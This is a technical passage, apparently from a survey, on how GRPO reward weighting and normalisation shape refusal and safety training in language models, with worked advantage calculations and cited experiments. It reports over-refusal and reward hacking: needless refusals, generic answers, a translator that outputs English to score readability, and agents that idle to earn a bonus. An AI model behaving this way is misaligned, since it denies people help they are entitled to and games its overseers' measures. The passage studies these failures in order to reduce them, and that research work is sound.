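Many groups contain only two of the three kinds of answer. For example, a policy asked for a burglary guide may either refuse or comply, because there is no safe way to provide one. Suppose it refuses six times and complies twice, with w_h = 1 and w_r = 0.

| w_s | With division by σ: refusal, unsafe help | Without it: refusal, unsafe help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.58, +1.73 | −0.025, +0.075 |
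| 1.1 | +0.58, −1.73 | +0.025, −0.075 |
| 10 | +0.58, −1.73 | +2.25, −6.75 |

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the weights determine only the sign of the advantages. Raising w_s from 0.9 to 1.1 reverses the direction of training, but raising it from 1.1 to 10 has no effect on the advantages. Without the division, the advantages pass smoothly through zero and keep growing with the margin.

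Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this cancellation occurs in any group with two reward levels. A group of two answers can have at most two levels, so only the sign of the reward difference affects the advantages, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, list the cases for two answers and two rewards of 0 or 1. Using the sample standard deviation, they get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 for total rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. When the other answer satisfies neither reward, an answer that satisfies both therefore gets the same advantage as one that satisfies only one. Without division by the standard deviation, the pair 0 and 2 gets advantages of ±1 and the other two pairs get ±0.5.

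When all three kinds of answer are present, the weights do affect the relative sizes. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, describe the standard deviation as a single scaling factor that the whole group shares, with the weights intact in the numerator. In the worked group with w_s = 3 and no penalty, the advantages stand in the ratio 1 : 5 : −7 whether or not the program divides by σ. (The shared factor also depends on how the reward dimensions vary together, which is one motive for separate normalisation.)

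Dividing by the group's standard deviation prevents a developer from making one prompt count more than another by changing the weights. For example, a policy might refuse half the time on both a harmful prompt and a borderline one, and otherwise help, unsafely on the harmful prompt and safely on the borderline one. The rewards for refusing and helping then differ by w_s − (w_h + w_r) on the harmful prompt and by w_h + w_r on the borderline one. GRPO turns both differences into advantages of ±1. Without the division, weights of w_s = 30, w_h = 1 and w_r = 0 would give advantages of ±14.5 on the harmful prompt and ±0.5 on the borderline one.

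Whether that is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Raising w_s won't make harmful prompts count for more, so a developer who wants that will have to add more of them. But the division also stops a careless choice of w_s from making harmful prompts outweigh borderline ones. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) instead defends the division as a step size that adapts to how much the rewards vary on each prompt.

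Yao, Wang and colleagues published a reward of this kind in full, in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer questions about images. Their first reward deliberately favored refusing, and their second reversed the order on ambiguous prompts:

| Prompt | First reward: refuse, answer | Second reward: refuse, answer |
|---|---|---|
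| Risky | +3.0, −3.0 | +2.0, −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5, +1.5 | −1.5, +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0, +0.5 | −0.2, +0.5 |

Under the first reward, refusing earns 6 points more on risky prompts and 1.5 more on ambiguous ones. If nothing else in the reward varied, GRPO would treat those gaps as equal. On a test set with ambiguous prompts, a larger judge model found reward hacking, which included needless refusals and generic answers, in 48.1% of the smallest model's outputs under the first reward and 30.6% under the second. The second reward also rewarded matching a reference answer, so the drop can't be attributed to the change of sign alone.

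A switch could also make training unstable when the two rewards are close. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* reports that in early experiments with the safety weight w_s about equal to the refusal penalty, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe compliance. In the three-answer model, the two rewards tie at w_s = w_h + w_r, which is close to that setting. The comparison is only approximate, because the penalty in those experiments applied only to harmless prompts. The remedy was to set w_s far above the penalty.

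### How grader error makes refusing pay

If the grader is always right, answering a harmless prompt earns more reward than refusing it for any positive weights. A refusal earns w_s − w_r and an answer earns w_s + w_h. The safety weight w_s cancels when the two are compared, so the answer scores higher by w_h + w_r.

One source is a grader that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. Suppose it marks a harmless answer unsafe with probability q. The answer's expected reward falls to w_h + (1 − q)w_s, while the refusal still gets w_s − w_r. Answering has the higher expected reward only when

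w_h + w_r > q·w_s

or, in terms of the ratio, when k is greater than q. With w_s = 3, w_h = 1 and no penalty, answering pays as long as the grader errs less than a third of the time. With w_s = 10, the limit drops to 10%, and a refusal penalty of 1 raises it again to 20%. This is the inequality from the worked group with q in place of u, since training treats an answer that the grader wrongly calls unsafe just like one that really is.

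The other graders make mistakes too. Let h be the average helpfulness score of the policy's answers, m the share of refusals that the refusal detector misses, and a the share of real answers that it wrongly flags. The condition becomes

h·w_h + (1 − m − a)·w_r > q·w_s

A policy that answers badly has a low h, so it gains less reward from answering. A refusal detector that misses one refusal in five and wrongly flags one answer in ten reduces the effective penalty to 70% of the value the developer chose.

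These conditions compare expected rewards, which GRPO follows without the division by σ, but not exactly with it. Take a group with seven refusals and one answer, and let k be less than 1. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if the grader marks it safe and −2.65 if the grader marks it unsafe, however large w_s is. The average is 2.65 × (1 − 2q), which is positive whenever q is below one half. With w_s = 30 and w_h = 1, refusing has the higher expected reward once q passes 3.3%, but in these groups GRPO still reinforces the answer on average until q reaches 50%.

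Li and colleagues worked out where such a process ends up, though they had a different problem in mind: a hard reward, such as a correct answer in mathematics, combined with an easy one, such as brevity. Their model policy has three options. One earns nothing, one always earns the easy reward, and one earns the hard reward with some probability. Subtract w_h from every total in the refusal model and the options match exactly: unsafe help earns nothing, refusing earns a sure w_s − (w_h + w_r), and a harmless answer earns w_s with probability 1 − q. They followed the average update for groups of eight until one option took over. In refusal terms, their results give the smallest k at which answering wins:

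| Grader's error rate q | Without division by σ | GRPO, starting from 85% answers, 5% refusals | GRPO, starting from 10% answers, 60% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | any k above 0 | any k above 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | about 1 |

Unsafe help makes up the rest of each starting policy. When errors are rare, GRPO tolerates them better than the expected rewards would suggest, and the exact weights hardly matter. When errors are common, the outcome depends heavily on the starting policy. A policy that already refuses most of the time ends up always refusing, unless the developer sets k to about 1, where a refusal scores no better than an answer marked unsafe. These are numerical results for a single prompt and a policy with one adjustable number per option. In the team's real training runs on mathematics, reducing the weight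 of the easy reward delayed its dominance but did not reliably prevent it.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related distortion in models that predict the probability of random events. Dividing by σ made GRPO overestimate the advantage of overconfident predictions, and removing the division left the estimates roughly unbiased. So when the reward is partly random, the division can make GRPO favor a behavior other than the one with the highest expected reward, though in refusal training with rare errors this shift happens to help.

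This tolerance assumes that grading errors occur at random and independently for each answer. A grader that reacts to the word "kill" will probably mark nearly every answer about killing a Python process as unsafe. Its average error rate may be 2%, but on that prompt q is close to 1. Refusing then scores higher than answering whenever k is below 1, and dividing by σ scales the mistaken advantages to full size.

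### How refusal locks in

Now suppose that the grader is perfect, but the policy already answers a certain borderline prompt only 2% of the time. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one answer is

1 − 0.98⁸ = 0.149

The other 85% are zero-variance groups, in which all eight answers are refusals. Even a penalty of 100 would not change their advantages, because it would lower every reward and the group mean by the same amount.

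Of the 15% of groups that contain an answer, 93% contain exactly one. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each refusal gets −0.38, whatever the penalty. Doubling w_r to reduce over-refusal therefore produces neither more groups with an answer nor larger advantages within them. Averaged over all groups, GRPO shifts the odds between answering and refusing about a ninth as fast as it would if the policy answered half the time. Without the division by σ, the advantages grow with w_h + w_r, but the other 85% of groups still contribute nothing.

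Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, did the same sum for models that write code, with "solves the problem" in place of "answers the prompt". They calculated the success rate below which more than half of all groups have zero variance:

| Group size | Success rate below which most groups give no signal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% |
| 8 | 8.3% |
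| 16 | 4.2% |
| 32 | 2.1% |

Doubling the group size only halves the threshold, so lowering it much this way takes a lot of compute. The experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, after long imitation training, fell from an 8.5% success rate at step 50 of GRPO to 2.0% at step 200 and never regained its earlier peak. A DeepSeek model that started at 35–41% did not collapse. But a group without reward differences doesn't push the policy in either direction, so the threshold can explain why the Qwen model stayed low but not why it fell. A small KL penalty, which might have been expected to keep the policy near its starting point, made the results worse.

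Zero-variance groups are common even in ordinary runs. In a run on mathematics problems with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of training steps, rising from 54% early in the run to 62% late. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that loss curves and accuracy can look stable while this happens. In refusal training, a developer could detect the problem by tracking the refusal rate on harmless prompts separately from the average reward.

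### What the three-answer model leaves out

Many graders return fractions instead of 0 or 1, so a group of eight refusals can still produce nonzero advantages. One refusal may score 0.92 for safety and another 0.91, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by σ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. After the division, both groups have the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22), although the second group's answers barely differ in quality. In that paper's test, training without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) uses a simpler precaution in its reward against refusing, rounding the classifier's score to two decimals so that tiny fluctuations don't turn into advantages.

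In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text simulation, with a large reward for success and a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation in reward. Wang proved that the bonus's coefficient then cancels out, provided that no other term varies as much, and tested this with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages showed no trend across these values, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to predict well by doing nothing useful. Removing only the division by σ restored performance to that of agents trained without the bonus.

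The equivalent in refusal training would be a policy that always refuses a borderline prompt, with a small bonus for politeness or brevity. The refusal penalty would cancel because every response in the group would receive it, so GRPO would use the bonus to make the refusals more polite or shorter, even though the model should not be refusing. None of these experiments tested that case, but the result follows from the same algebra.

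The model also leaves out answers that decline part of a request and help with the rest. Kim and Kumar use a five-point scale of refusal severity on which the second-mildest grade includes declining the exact request but offering a useful safe alternative. If such an answer gets full marks for safety, half marks for helpfulness and half the refusal penalty, then with w_s = 3, w_h = 1 and w_r = 1 it scores 3, between a refusal (2) and safe help (4). If two of the four refusals in the worked group were answers of this kind, each would get an advantage of +0.45, and the two remaining refusals would each get −0.45. Partial credit matters most for harmful prompts, where full help is unsafe, because it gives the policy a higher-scoring alternative to a flat refusal. If the refusal detector counts both partial answers as ordinary refusals, each scores 2.5 and its advantage drops to +0.12, so GRPO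 barely reinforces it.

The biggest simplification is treating each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to refuse a request for a burglary guide can also make it refuse a question about locks. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) examined this in models trained by imitation. Halving the weight on harmful examples improved compliance on most over-refusal tests, but safety scores on two other tests fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and from 0.98 to 0.88. GRPO calculates advantages differently, but it also changes parameters shared across prompts.

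Yao and colleagues' results may show the same thing under GRPO. They also trained on a set with no ambiguous prompts, where the first reward gave 3 points more for answering a harmless question than for refusing it. The judge still found reward hacking in 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs. Some of that may have come from generic answers or from a length penalty that favored short replies. But if refusing risky prompts generalized to harmless ones, then weights that look right for individual prompts can still make a model over-refuse. Generalization can also help the developer. A policy that learns to answer some borderline questions may start answering others that it used to refuse every time, and the refusal penalty can then start to affect training on those questions.

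## Replacing the fixed weighted sum

Under GRPO, safety and helpfulness usually don't influence training equally even when a developer gives them the same weight, because a reward's influence also depends on how much its scores vary among the answers in a group. Several methods replace the fixed weighted sum to correct this. Researchers have tested most of them on mathematics, code or translation, and very few on refusals.

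### Stated and effective weights

For each reward dimension j, let w_j be its weight and σ_j the standard deviation of its scores within the group. Let z_j be an answer's standardised score, which is the score minus the group's mean, divided by σ_j. If σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum, GRPO gives the answer an advantage of

A = Σ_j (w_j·σ_j / σ) · z_j

The factor in brackets is the effective weight. The developer chooses w_j, but σ_j depends on the answers and the grader. Suppose a group's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, while a safety classifier scores every answer between 0.95 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both rewards have the same w_j, helpfulness has ten times the effective weight of safety.

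In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for very large groups. If two unrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second. The team saw this effect when training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with separate scores for accuracy and readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation and scored 0.99 for readability. The team attributes this to the larger spread of the readability scores.

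The imbalance can be large. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model on mathematics problems for agreement among its sampled answers and for its own confidence. When they added the two rewards before standardising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the gradient as agreement.

The denominator σ depends on how the dimensions vary together:

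σ² = Σ_j w_j²σ_j² + 2 Σ_{i<j} w_i·w_j·Cov(i, j)

As Hu and colleagues point out, dimensions that rise and fall together increase σ and shrink every advantage in the group, while opposed dimensions reduce σ and enlarge the advantages. Safety and helpfulness are opposed in the previous section's worked group, which has four refusals, two safe helpful answers and two unsafe ones. Their variances are 0.1875 and 0.25 and their covariance is −0.125, so with equal weights of 1, σ² is 0.1875 and σ is 0.43. If the two dimensions were uncorrelated, σ would be 0.66 and every advantage would be about a third smaller.

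Hu and colleagues worry mainly that a reward with large scores can dominate σ. In their example of four answers and three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91% of σ². Their remedy, CorrGRPO, keeps the numerator (the weighted total minus the group's mean) but replaces each covariance in the denominator with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. In the worked group, the correlation is −0.58, so the denominator becomes √(2 − 1.15) = 0.92. The advantages are then +0.82 for safe help and −0.27 for both a refusal and unsafe help.

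CorrGRPO multiplies all of a group's advantages by the same positive number, so the effective weights don't change relative to one another. Refusals and unsafe help still tie, as they do under GRPO. The multiplication changes only the group's influence relative to other groups.

CorrGRPO also has a weakness on harmful prompts, where it can produce very large advantages. If every sampled answer is either a refusal or unsafe help, safety and helpfulness are perfectly negatively correlated and the correlations add up to zero. Hu and colleagues note this and add a small constant to keep the denominator positive, which in their code would make it 0.001. With six refusals, two unsafe answers and weights of 1.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, each refusal would get an advantage of +25 and each unsafe answer −75, compared with +0.58 and −1.73 under GRPO.

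Hu and colleagues ran one test that resembles refusal training. They trained agents to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool output, with equal rewards for utility and security. An agent can earn the security reward by avoiding tools. On Agent Security Bench, which they did not use for training, GRPO reduced Qwen2.5-7B's success on tasks without an attack from 64.75% to 30%, while CorrGRPO reduced it only to 59.75%. Results in the training environment were mixed, with a large gain in the combined score for a 3-billion-parameter model and a slight loss for Qwen3-8B. The team did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

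### Standardising each dimension separately

*Separate normalisation* removes σ_j from the effective weight. In MO-GRPO, an answer's advantage is the sum of its standardised scores, Σ_j z_j. In the worked group, GRPO's advantage correlates at 0.33 with safety and 0.58 with helpfulness, while MO-GRPO's correlates at 0.46 with both. On the Japanese translation task, Ichihara and colleagues found that MO-GRPO slightly improved both accuracy and readability. A judge model preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

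GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in January 2026, adds weights and a further step:

1. Standardise each dimension within the group to get z_j.
2. Multiply by the weights and add, H = Σ_j w_j·z_j.
3. Standardise H over the whole batch, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation (plus a small constant).

Standardised scores average zero within each group, so the batch mean is already zero and step 3 only rescales the advantages. This keeps them from growing as developers add rewards. Some runs failed to converge when the team left out step 3.

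Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two-answer example from the previous section. These are the advantages before step 3, using the sample standard deviation:

| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

Under GDPO, an answer that wins on both rewards gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward.

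In the worked group, six of the eight answers are safe, so a safe answer's standardised safety score is +0.58 and an unsafe one's is −1.73. Helpfulness splits evenly, giving +1 for help and −1 for a refusal. With equal weights:

| Method | Refusal | Safe help | Unsafe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| CorrGRPO | −0.27 | +0.82 | −0.27 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | −0.42 | +1.58 | −0.73 |

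If this group were the whole batch, step 3 would divide by 0.92 and give −0.46, +1.72 and −0.80.

GDPO now discourages unsafe answers more than refusals, but only because unsafe answers are rarer in this group. If the policy wrote two refusals and four unsafe answers, the figures would swap, and GDPO would discourage refusals more. The weights still determine whether training reinforces either behavior. In the worked group, GDPO discourages both when k = (helpfulness weight + refusal penalty) / safety weight is between 0.58 and 1.73. Under GRPO, the range is 0.5 to 1.5.

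Separate normalisation breaks fewer ties than Liu and colleagues suggest. They describe three answers that each have a total reward of 1, two from the first reward and one from the second, and say that GDPO gives nonzero advantages. With equal weights it doesn't, because the two sets of standardised scores are mirror images and cancel. The same happens in any group that contains only refusals and unsafe help, where the combined score is

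H = (w_s − w_h − w_r) · z_s

with a separately scored refusal penalty w_r. The sign follows the same rule as under GRPO, but the size now grows with the gap between the weights. For six refusals and two unsafe answers with w_h = 1 and no penalty, raising w_s from 1.1 to 10 increases a refusal's score before the batch step from +0.06 to +5.2. Under GRPO it stays at +0.58.

Raising the safety weight therefore makes harmful prompts count for more, but it can also leave borderline ones with very little influence. Suppose a batch is split evenly between harmful and borderline prompts like those in the previous section, and the policy refuses each half the time. With w_s = 30 and w_h = 1, the final advantages are ±1.41 on the harmful prompts and only ±0.05 on the borderline ones. Han (2026) notes in *Safety as a Budget* that dividing by any batch-wide scale has this effect.

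#### What equal influence costs

Giving every reward dimension the same spread enlarges rare differences, including those caused by grading mistakes. Suppose the policy answers a borderline prompt four times and refuses it four times, and the grader wrongly marks one of the answers unsafe. With equal weights, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −0.77, the same as a refusal. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it −1.65 and each refusal −0.62, so it penalizes the wrongly marked answer far more than a refusal.

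A bigger danger is that separate normalisation magnifies trivial differences. Suppose a classifier gives four refusals a safety score of 0.99 and four good answers 0.98, because the answers at least discuss an alarming subject. Under GRPO this difference has almost no effect, and each good answer gets +1 and each refusal −1. Under separate normalisation, the 0.01 gap in safety becomes as large as the gap between no help and full help, and with equal weights the two cancel exactly. With a safety weight of 3, refusals get +2 and good answers −2 before the batch step. Real scores would be noisier, which would weaken the reversal, and setting a minimum for σ_j would prevent it. But none of the tests described below checks for this problem.

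#### Tests of GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. For tool calling, they trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3, and averaged the results over five runs. For mathematics, they rewarded correctness and staying within 4,000 tokens, and sampled 16 answers per problem. For coding, they rewarded passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors. The table shows selected results.

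| Test and measures | Starting model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B: accuracy, correct format | 17.9%, 4.7% | 30.2%, 76.3% | 32.8%, 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B: accuracy, correct format | 31.9%, 58.4% | 39.2%, 81.6% | 40.9%, 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B: accuracy, too long | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B: accuracy, too long | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
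| AIME, Qwen3 4B: accuracy, too long | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |
| Codeforces, DeepSeek-R1 7B: tests passed, too long, errors | 46.5%, 82.8%, 27.8% | 69.5%, 16.9%, 2.5% | 69.4%, 13.6%, 1.8% |

Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer answers over the length limit than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but had higher accuracy in only 10. Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO on tool calling without dividing by σ. The smaller model's accuracy stayed close to its accuracy with standard GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format. One possible reason is that dividing by σ enlarges the signal from groups in which only the small format reward varies.

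Results from other teams are mixed. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) separately normalises fractional scores for the correctness, coverage and language of image captions, and reports better results than with GRPO. Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards in their coding experiments. GDPO's average across four benchmarks was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

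Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GDPO for safety in *REFLECTOR*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B by imitation to interrupt itself and reflect when an answer was turning harmful. They then used GDPO to reward harmless final answers, with a bonus of λ if the model had reflected first and a penalty of λ if it reflected but still gave a harmful answer. After imitation training alone, the model resisted 88.2% of attacks that hide a harmful request inside a puzzle, and GDPO raised this to 92.3%. Raising λ from 0.3 to 0.8 left resistance to these attacks about the same but lowered accuracy on a general robustness test from 68.3% to 60.0%.

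The effect of λ is puzzling because, if GDPO standardises the bonus separately, the size of λ cancels, and 0.3 and 0.8 should give the same advantages. But the advantage formula in the main text standardises the sum of the two rewards, as GRPO does, which would let λ affect the advantages. Ma and colleagues did not compare GDPO with GRPO in their main experiments. They also measured safety only on harmful requests, so they could not detect over-refusal.

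### Making one reward depend on another

Liu and colleagues also tested whether lowering a weight has the expected effect. In their mathematics runs, keeping an answer short was much easier than getting it right. With either method, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the correctness weight fixed at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only reducing it to 0.25 clearly increased that share.

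Their remedy is to count the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold t:

r_easy = r_easy if r_hard ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Giving the length reward only to short answers that were also correct raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its answers were too long. The conditional reward also made the effects of changing the length weight more predictable.

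In refusal training, safety is usually the easier objective. A modest cut in the safety weight may therefore do little to reduce refusals, though Liu and colleagues' evidence comes only from mathematics. Their remedy is also harder to apply, because the right condition depends on the prompt. Without a refusal penalty, the possible rewards are:

| Rule | Refusal | Safe help | Unsafe help |
|---|---|---|---|
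| Plain weighted sum | w_s | w_s + w_h | w_h |
| Helpfulness counts only if the answer is safe | w_s | w_s + w_h | 0 |
| Safety counts only if the answer is helpful | 0 | w_s + w_h | w_h |

If helpfulness counts only in safe answers, a refusal outscores unsafe help whatever the weights. But GRPO also reinforces refusals over a wider range of weights than it does with the plain sum. In the worked group, it reinforces them whenever w_h is less than w_s, rather than only when w_h is less than half of w_s.

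Liu and colleagues advise making the easier reward depend on the harder one. Here, that would mean counting safety only in helpful answers. On a request for a burglary guide, unsafe help would then earn more than a refusal, so the rule makes sense only for prompts that the developer already knows to be harmless. On those prompts, a helpful answer still earns w_h even if the grader wrongly marks it unsafe, while a refusal earns nothing, so grader error no longer gives refusing the higher reward.

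### Weights that change during training

The right weights shift as the policy changes, so some methods adjust them during training. Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Lu and colleagues that resets the weights according to either the gradients or progress on the combined objectives.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), work directly on the gradients, using PPO. GAPO calculates a gradient for each objective, rescales each one according to its length and finds their shortest weighted average. A small step in this direction improves all the objectives unless they directly oppose each other. The simplest version gives every gradient the same length, so with two objectives the shortest average is an equal mixture. GAPO therefore does to gradients roughly what separate normalisation does to scores, and the effective weights change whenever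 the gradients' original lengths do.

They trained Mistral-7B on prompts from a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF and scored the results with learned models of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| PPO on harmlessness alone | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| GAPO, simplest version | 7.48 | 7.92 |

The model trained on harmlessness alone refused most prompts. GAPO improved both scores, but the comparison doesn't include a refusal rate on harmless prompts, so it can't show how much over-refusal remained.

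#### Setting a limit instead of a weight

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets the developer set a limit on harm instead of a weight. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below a limit d. Each answer's reward is

r = helpfulness − λ · harm

where the *multiplier* λ acts as the weight on harm. After each step, the program updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average harm − d))

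where η sets the speed of adjustment. If the limit is 5% and the policy causes harm in 15% of its answers, λ rises and harm costs more. Once harm falls below 5%, λ falls again and helpfulness counts for more. Safe RLHF used PPO, with one learned model for helpfulness and another for harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this as the standard setup and adds an upper bound on the multiplier.

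A policy can satisfy a limit on harm by refusing everything, and only the helpfulness reward discourages this. Li and colleagues say that Safe RLHF often produces harmless but unhelpful answers, and that it is more complex and less stable than ordinary preference training. Their own comparison doesn't show the first problem, since Safe RLHF more than doubled the helpfulness score while harmlessness barely changed.

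Moving the method to GRPO creates another problem. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that adding the penalty to the reward before standardising makes each multiplier change the shared denominator too. A larger multiplier on harm can therefore shrink the contributions of helpfulness and of every other limit. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. Their costs are 0 or 1, so a limit is the highest acceptable rate of violations.

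Tests of the method covered a driving benchmark, a mathematics task, and a grid puzzle with 1% limits on stepping into lava and on running low on battery. Across the three, the method kept to its limits better without losing task performance. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same design to train robots. Neither paper deals with refusals.

#### Limits on both harm and refusals

Han applied the method to refusals in November 2026, training a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Separate limits capped harmful help at 10% of harmful prompts and refusals at 10% of harmless ones. An open model with 4 billion parameters graded each answer by estimating the probabilities that it gave harmful help, that it refused and that it was useful.

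Plain GRPO cancels the multiplier completely on harmful prompts. If p is the estimated probability of harmful help, an answer's base reward is 1 − p, and with the penalty it becomes

r = 1 − (1 + λ)·p

Dividing by σ cancels the factor 1 + λ, as it cancels any change of scale. In three runs, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. On test prompts, 10.2% of answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% for GRPO with no limits. Dropping the division by σ, or standardising the reward and the penalty separately, lets the multiplier affect training.

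GRPO needs a grader that ranks answers correctly, but a limit also needs the grader's average to be accurate, because it compares that average with a fixed number. If the grader overstates a rate by b, a limit of d makes training aim for a true rate of d − b. On harmless prompts, Han's grader gave an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. A limit of 0.10 then corresponds to a true rate of −0.06, which no policy can reach, so the refusal multiplier kept rising and pushed the policy to comply. Han corrected the estimates with a mapping fitted to judged answers from training prompts, but kept the raw scores in the base reward to preserve small differences between answers.

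Averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Method | Harmful answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Separate normalisation, limits, uncorrected grader | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Separate normalisation, limits, corrected grader | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| No division by σ, no limits | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| No division by σ, limits, uncorrected grader | 11.9% | 1.3% |
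| No division by σ, limits, corrected grader | 6.1% | 4.0% |

The mapping was fitted to labels from the same judge that scored the test answers, which could have made harm look lower than it was. But in the version without the division by σ, fitting it to another judge's labels raised harm only from 6.1% to 6.6%.

This experiment is the most direct evidence here that changing how GRPO combines rewards can reduce harm without widespread over-refusal. Over-refusal did rise from 1.3% to 4.0%, though on only 100 held-out harmless prompts chosen to look risky. On a wider set of 400 harmless prompts, Han reports at most 2%. The experiment barely tested the refusal limit, because with the corrected grader refusals never approached 10% and the limit's multiplier stayed at or near zero. A developer who wanted fewer than 4% would have to set a tighter limit, and Han's main comparison doesn't show how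 much harm that would add.

Learning the multiplier may also reduce harm more than fixing it at a similar value. In single runs without the division by σ, a multiplier on harm fixed at 2 gave 9.7% harmful answers, while a learned one that ended near 2.1 gave 7.1%. The limit does not guarantee the same harm rate on new prompts. With a better-calibrated grader, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% produced harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on the test set.

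None of these methods gets a signal from a group whose answers all have the same scores on every dimension, no matter how high the multiplier on a refusal limit rises. Han avoided zero-variance groups on harmful prompts by selecting prompts for which the original model produced both harmful and harmless answers in four attempts. Only 130 of 598 candidates met this criterion, and Han trained on 120 of them.

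## Experiments that change the reward formula

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from Alibaba's model-building team, provides the cleanest evidence on how a reward formula affects refusals. The team trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with two different rewards and kept the prompts and training method the same. They tested the model both when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first ("thinking").

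Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. The first reward used only the safety label:

r = 1 if both the reasoning and the answer are safe, and 0 otherwise

The second, which the team calls the hybrid reward, starts from a helpfulness score H that a separate reward model supplies:

- if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, r = min(−10, H)
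- if the answer is a refusal, r = min(−5, H)
- otherwise, r = H

The team used GSPO, which calculates advantages as GRPO does but clips whole answers instead of tokens. Every training prompt was a harmful request, either plainly worded or disguised. Before training, the team sampled eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. The results were:

| Mode and reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
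|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original model | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Thinking, original model | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Thinking, safety only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

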